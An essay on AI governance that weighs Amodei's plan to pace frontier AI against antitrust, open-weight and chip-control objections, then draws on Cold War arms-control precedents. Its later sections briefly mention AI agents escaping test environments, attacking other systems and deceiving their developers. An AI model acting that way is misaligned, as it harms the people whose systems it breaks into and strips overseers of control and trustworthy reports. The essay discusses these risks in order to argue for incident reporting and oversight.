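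Huang made the case for trust at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." Anthropic's business is at least consistent with that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the company as winning the commercial race, with two profitable quarters in a row. In its leaked stock market prospectus, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, so the warnings have evidently not ruined it. But customers may simply like its models, and Amodei offers no figures showing that its principles attract them. The Pentagon, a very large customer, left because of those principles. The claim that allies will trust American AI more if Washington admits the danger is so far only an assertion, and in June a government order cut their citizens off from two American models.

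Amodei does describe how caution could help a company recruit. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think it wants to hear about. The 1,171 signatures are some independent evidence that AI researchers care about the danger, but not that it decides where they work. And a researcher who picks Anthropic over OpenAI adds nothing to the American lead over China. To add to that lead, caution would have to attract researchers from abroad or keep them from leaving the United States, and Amodei gives no evidence that it does.

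### "So you can form a cartel"

The second step of Amodei's plan may conflict with the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Cartels usually agree to produce less, and a court might treat an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve their models more slowly as the same kind of deal. Amodei therefore wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

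Sacks refused, and told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He thought liability and the market already disciplined them. He also wrote that if the companies did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. That advice is odd given his refusal to relax antitrust law, because competitors might be sued for making such an agreement.

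A company can lawfully slow down by itself, and Sacks may have meant only that, but it would then lose ground to rivals that carry on. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making an agreement with each other. Amodei's November principles follow this approach. Sacks expects the companies to capture whoever writes and enforces the rules, so he objects to this as well, and his two objections together leave the companies no way to slow down collectively.

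Sacks's charge of capture deserves a serious answer. Audits and tests cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and he says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If Sacks is right about METR, the evaluators can't do the job the rest of the plan depends on. Karpf, who is no ally of Sacks, also objects to letting the industry police itself. A coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Karpf notes that Anthropic is in the lead.

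Amodei's later proposals answer some of these objections. The government would run the tests or license the testers, so companies could not just choose friendly ones. Amodei also wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with an AI law "should not protect AI companies from liability" and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company trying to escape lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that. The cost to small companies remains, though a rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most of them.

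Sacks's preference for liability has a precedent in European law. From December 9, 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove the maker was careless. This gives companies a reason to prevent harms they could have to pay for, but it works poorly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue. Amodei wants both liability and regulation for roughly that reason.

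Six competitors agreed at the White House to meet regularly about safety standards. Sacks welcomed the accord, and it has already softened his position in practice. Meetings on standards carry less antitrust risk than an agreement on speed, but they are the kind of discussion Amodei had asked the government to enable.

### Open models and chips for China

Elliot Leavy makes the narrower objection that pacing would cripple American open-weight models. He has a point about thresholds, which require safeguards to match a model's capabilities. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards, watch how people use it and switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can strip the safeguards out. Thresholds will therefore be hardest on open models, and Chinese developers could go on publishing theirs.

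But "cripple" is too strong for the near future. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed frontier in December, so a rule aimed at the most capable models would not affect it immediately. If the closed laboratories slowed down, open developers would also have time to catch up. The difficulty comes later, when open models reach a fixed threshold that the closed ones passed with safeguards. The United States would then have to either exempt them, which would defeat the rule's purpose, or leave the open-weight market to China, and none of Amodei's principles resolves this problem.

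Huang objects to the other half of the plan, the chip controls. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that Huang also dissented from the idea of a slowdown two days before Amodei's September essay, but he has opposed the controls for much longer. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that they had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and the policy had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He thinks the United States does better if the world's developers, including Chinese ones, build on American technology.

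Huang is right that controls give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have. But Nvidia still produces far more computing power than Huawei, so the controls continue to limit Chinese laboratories. Selling to China would keep it dependent on American chips, which might one day give the United States useful leverage. But it would also raise c in the calculation above, and so shorten any slowdown the United States could accept. That would undo Amodei's plan but wouldn't matter to Huang, who doesn't want a slowdown.

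### Does the plan feed the race?

Amodei's critics on the other side complain that he warns about a race while trying to win it. The Decoder called his June essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing", and Shultz accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War with the country whose help he most needs. Shultz thinks Amodei has no evidence that Chinese developers neglect alignment, and doubts his claim that American developers are "carefully preventing" the risk. The incidents of the summer make that claim about American developers hard to defend.

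Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. He argues that Amodei warns AI may escape everyone's control when discussing safety, but treats the same AI as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state when discussing China. Amodei can reply that he doesn't know which will happen and fears both, since he says China might either run into the alignment risks or avoid them. Bauschard's better argument is that an overwhelming American lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect.

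Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that Anthropic can push other companies harder toward safety if it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He concedes in a footnote that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could set a good example from second place, it has less excuse for pushing the frontier. He also considers Anthropic's idea of "the top" inadequate.

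Both sides can cite Anthropic's record, since the company has delayed a model and has also released models that set new records. The argument for a national lead is stronger than the argument for a corporate one, because if Anthropic fell behind OpenAI, the leader would still be subject to American law.

An American lead would threaten China less if the United States planned to use the extra time for safety work rather than to gain an advantage over China. While the lead was still growing, though, Beijing could not tell which the United States intended. Inspectors whom both governments trusted could tell the difference, but the accord's auditors report to the companies' own boards.

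## What the Cold War shows about admitting danger to a rival

The United States spent four decades trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in weapons that frightened both governments. American leaders sometimes admitted the danger while they competed. In two well-documented cases, the admission did them little harm and probably made both countries safer. In a third, the Soviet Union secretly built up a weapon that the United States had given up.

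### Locks, a hotline and accidental war

By the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons at NATO bases across Europe, some of them assigned to allied forces. A rogue officer or a panicked ally might have fired one without the president's permission. On June 6, 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy decided to buy locks called "permissive links" for all of these weapons, including those held by American troops (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*). The locks stop a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

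Washington also told Moscow about the idea. It had a selfish reason, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks as a precedent and suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. The Americans gave away little, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, although a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. It is hard to establish how much the Soviet Union's own controls owed to the American idea.

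In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, a direct communications link between the two governments. The State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* calls this their first agreement to give "concrete recognition" to the perils of modern nuclear weapons. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, American officials used the link to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have misread. The link outlasted the Cold War, and according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against hacking the American election.

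The admission was more explicit in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each side would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, and would give notice before launching a missile beyond its territory toward the other.

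Under the agreement, neither side gave up any warheads or let in inspectors, and each promised to improve its own safeguards only "as it deems necessary". The agreement could work without inspection because hiding an accident was dangerous for the side that hid it. If Moscow had kept quiet about a stray missile, Washington might have taken it for an attack and fired back.

The 1971 text is also more precise than what the United States and China have published about their 2026 channel for AI incidents, because it specifies which events a government must report.

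### Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva

In April 1982, President Ronald Reagan declared for the first time that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Reagan was building up American forces at the time. His administration was also trying to persuade Western Europeans to accept new cruise and Pershing missiles, and it was worried about the antinuclear movement. His statement was therefore partly an answer to protesters.

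Reagan did not treat it as a reason to disarm. In January 1984 he said he was ready to negotiate because he had "halted America's decline" (World History Commons, *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, 1985). On November 21, 1985, at the end of their first summit in Geneva, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put the sentence into a joint statement, which adds that any conflict between their countries "could have catastrophic consequences" (Reagan Library, 1985).

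Reagan didn't have to give up any weapons to make the admission. He and Gorbachev did promise not to seek military superiority, which was awkward for a president in the middle of an arms buildup, but they set no limits for judging whether he had kept that promise. By contrast, when they endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arsenals, "appropriately applied", they said that negotiators would agree on ways to verify any reductions.

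Moscow did not treat the statement as a reason to push ahead, but the statement didn't bring quick results either. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, found that momentum on arms control had almost disappeared after Geneva. Gorbachev's letter of January 14, 1986, which proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, surprised the administration. Advisers argued for more than a month, and Reagan's reply dealt with only the first part of the proposal. According to Klein's account for History.com, the two countries' stockpiles peaked that year at about 70,000 warheads.

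At Geneva, the leaders asked experts to study centers for reducing nuclear risk. Twenty-two months later, their governments signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), with Reagan's sentence in its preamble. In December 1987, they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-based missiles, including the ones Reagan had sent to Europe, and to let each other's inspectors watch. Gorbachev's reforms and a change in Soviet military thinking that began before he took power probably explain more of these agreements than Reagan's sentence does.

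The episode still counts against the argument that admitting danger handicaps a country. Reagan acknowledged the danger of nuclear war for years while he kept arming, and he gave up missiles only when he could verify that the Soviets were doing the same. A hawk can fairly answer that Gorbachev bargained because of the missiles, whatever Reagan said about the danger. That is a reason for a country to be strong when it admits danger, and by most measures of computing power the United States is ahead of China in AI.

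### Nixon's renunciation

Critics of acknowledgment have a much better case in biological weapons. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon warned that their effects could be uncontrollable and might include global epidemics, and he renounced them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research, but the Soviet Union did not match this restraint.

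Milton Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a "massive expansion" of the program to the end of 1971, after Nixon had renounced biological weapons. On April 10, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet program violated the treaty from the day it came into force in March 1975.

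The program grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for a major war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. American and British officials learned much of this only in 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected. Gorbachev, who had agreed with Reagan about nuclear war, then denied to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the program existed. Politburo documents show that he knew of it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

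Inspectors might have caught the violation earlier. Britain's draft of the convention had provided for them, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision when they negotiated the final text.

It is less clear that Nixon's candor encouraged Moscow. Raymond Zilinskas, Leitenberg's coauthor on a history of the program, found in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that Soviet officials distrusted the renunciation. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret program that the renunciation was a trick and that the Americans were still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do so too. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known better but may not have passed on what they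 knew.

Others in Moscow had their own reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which the Soviet Union was far behind. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to fend off colleagues who thought germ weapons were useless compared with nuclear ones. Nixon's decision may even have helped those colleagues for a time. The generals also worried about war with China, and they expected to keep a new program secret, which would give them a weapon nobody had prepared for.

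An American deception operation made the renunciation harder to believe. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by midyear. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception "may have led to" the huge Soviet expansion in anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to break the treaty. The question can't be settled while the Soviet military's files on the program remain closed.

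The Soviet Union gained secret biological weapons, but they were less useful than the size of the program suggests. Leitenberg found that Soviet bombers could not have carried them to any part of the United States except Alaska. They could have reached Western Europe and China, and NATO was badly prepared. The United States gave up a weapon that its officials thought had little military use, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving up frontier AI would mean giving up something far more valuable.

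### What the Americans gave away

The three cases turned out differently mainly because the Americans made different concessions. The table shows what a dishonest rival could gain from each kind of concession and what the equivalent concession would be in AI.

| Concession | Cold War example | What a dishonest rival gains | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a danger | The Geneva statement | Little, unless the admission leads to restraint | A president says AI could escape human control |
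| Sharing a safety measure | The idea of nuclear locks | Safer weapons, and perhaps more freedom to deploy them | American officials explain how to contain an agent during tests |
| Giving up a capability without verification | Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention | A weapon its rival no longer has | American laboratories stop training because China promises to stop |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 does not fit any of these rows because inspectors checked what each side gave up. Amodei's proposal for verified agreements with China is closer to that treaty than to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

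Nixon's fear of epidemics was part of his argument for giving up biological weapons, which gives some support to the claim that acknowledging a danger leads to restraint. But his officials' low opinion of the weapons made the decision much easier, and Reagan's fear of nuclear war did not stop him from arming.

Sharing safety measures can also reveal capabilities. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet germ weapons research after 1972 followed one already visible in the earlier American program, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets. An AI incident report could do similar damage. Beijing would need to know how an agent got out of its test environment, but a full record of the attack might also teach a Chinese laboratory how to train a model that is better at hacking.

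### Where AI differs

People on several sides of the AI debate use the Cold War as a guide. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Mark Beall (2025) cited the Cuban missile crisis and said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", which closely resembles Reagan's sentence. Like Reagan, he also wanted to compete. He proposed telling Beijing that America would outcompete it commercially and militarily, while staying open to a narrow deal on superintelligence if the two sides could verify it. Jake Sullivan (2026), who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, points to a more recent precedent in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

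Some analysts doubt that China would be a willing partner. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, reads Beijing's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organization as an attempt to build a rival to Western institutions. In a report on genetics, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recalled Cold War cooperation in space but expected little like it between the American and Chinese governments. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* objects to the Cold War comparison, arguing that the destructiveness of nuclear weapons made war irrational, whereas no similar restraint exists in a winner-takes-all race to AGI.

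The most obvious difference from the Cold War is that private companies own the technology. Kennedy could order locks for the weapons in Europe because they belonged to his government. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between the superpowers and another between perhaps five companies. A president can't warn Beijing about a runaway agent if the company that built it hasn't told him, and OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose July's attack on Hugging Face. An incident channel with China would therefore work much better if American companies had to report to Washington first.

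The safety measures are also less mature. Engineers know why a lock works, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that people generally cannot understand how advanced machine-learning systems work internally. The United States can tell China about isolating test systems and monitoring agents, but it has no proven way to keep a very capable model under control.

Diplomacy was slow even when it succeeded. Eight years passed between the hotline and the agreement on accidents. The risk reduction centers took 22 months from the Geneva statement, more than twice the longest common estimate of the American lead in AI. An AI agreement that took that long to negotiate would cover models that developers had stopped building.

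Cheating on an AI agreement would probably be easier to hide than cheating on missile limits, because satellites could count missiles. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* accepts that AI lacks state control and reliable verification tools, but still urges nuclear experts to help adapt their methods. Biological weapons were similarly hard to monitor, and the Soviet Union hid much of its program inside an apparently civilian drug and biotechnology industry. Satellites can spot a large data center, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

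The Cold War incentive to report accidents to a rival applies only partly to AI. Suppose American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Washington would badly want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered the break-in, much as it would have wanted Moscow to know that a stray missile was an accident. But if a model deceived its developers inside a closed laboratory, no foreign government would mistake that for an attack, and the company could keep it quiet at little risk to itself. Yet these may be the failures that other laboratories most need to hear about.
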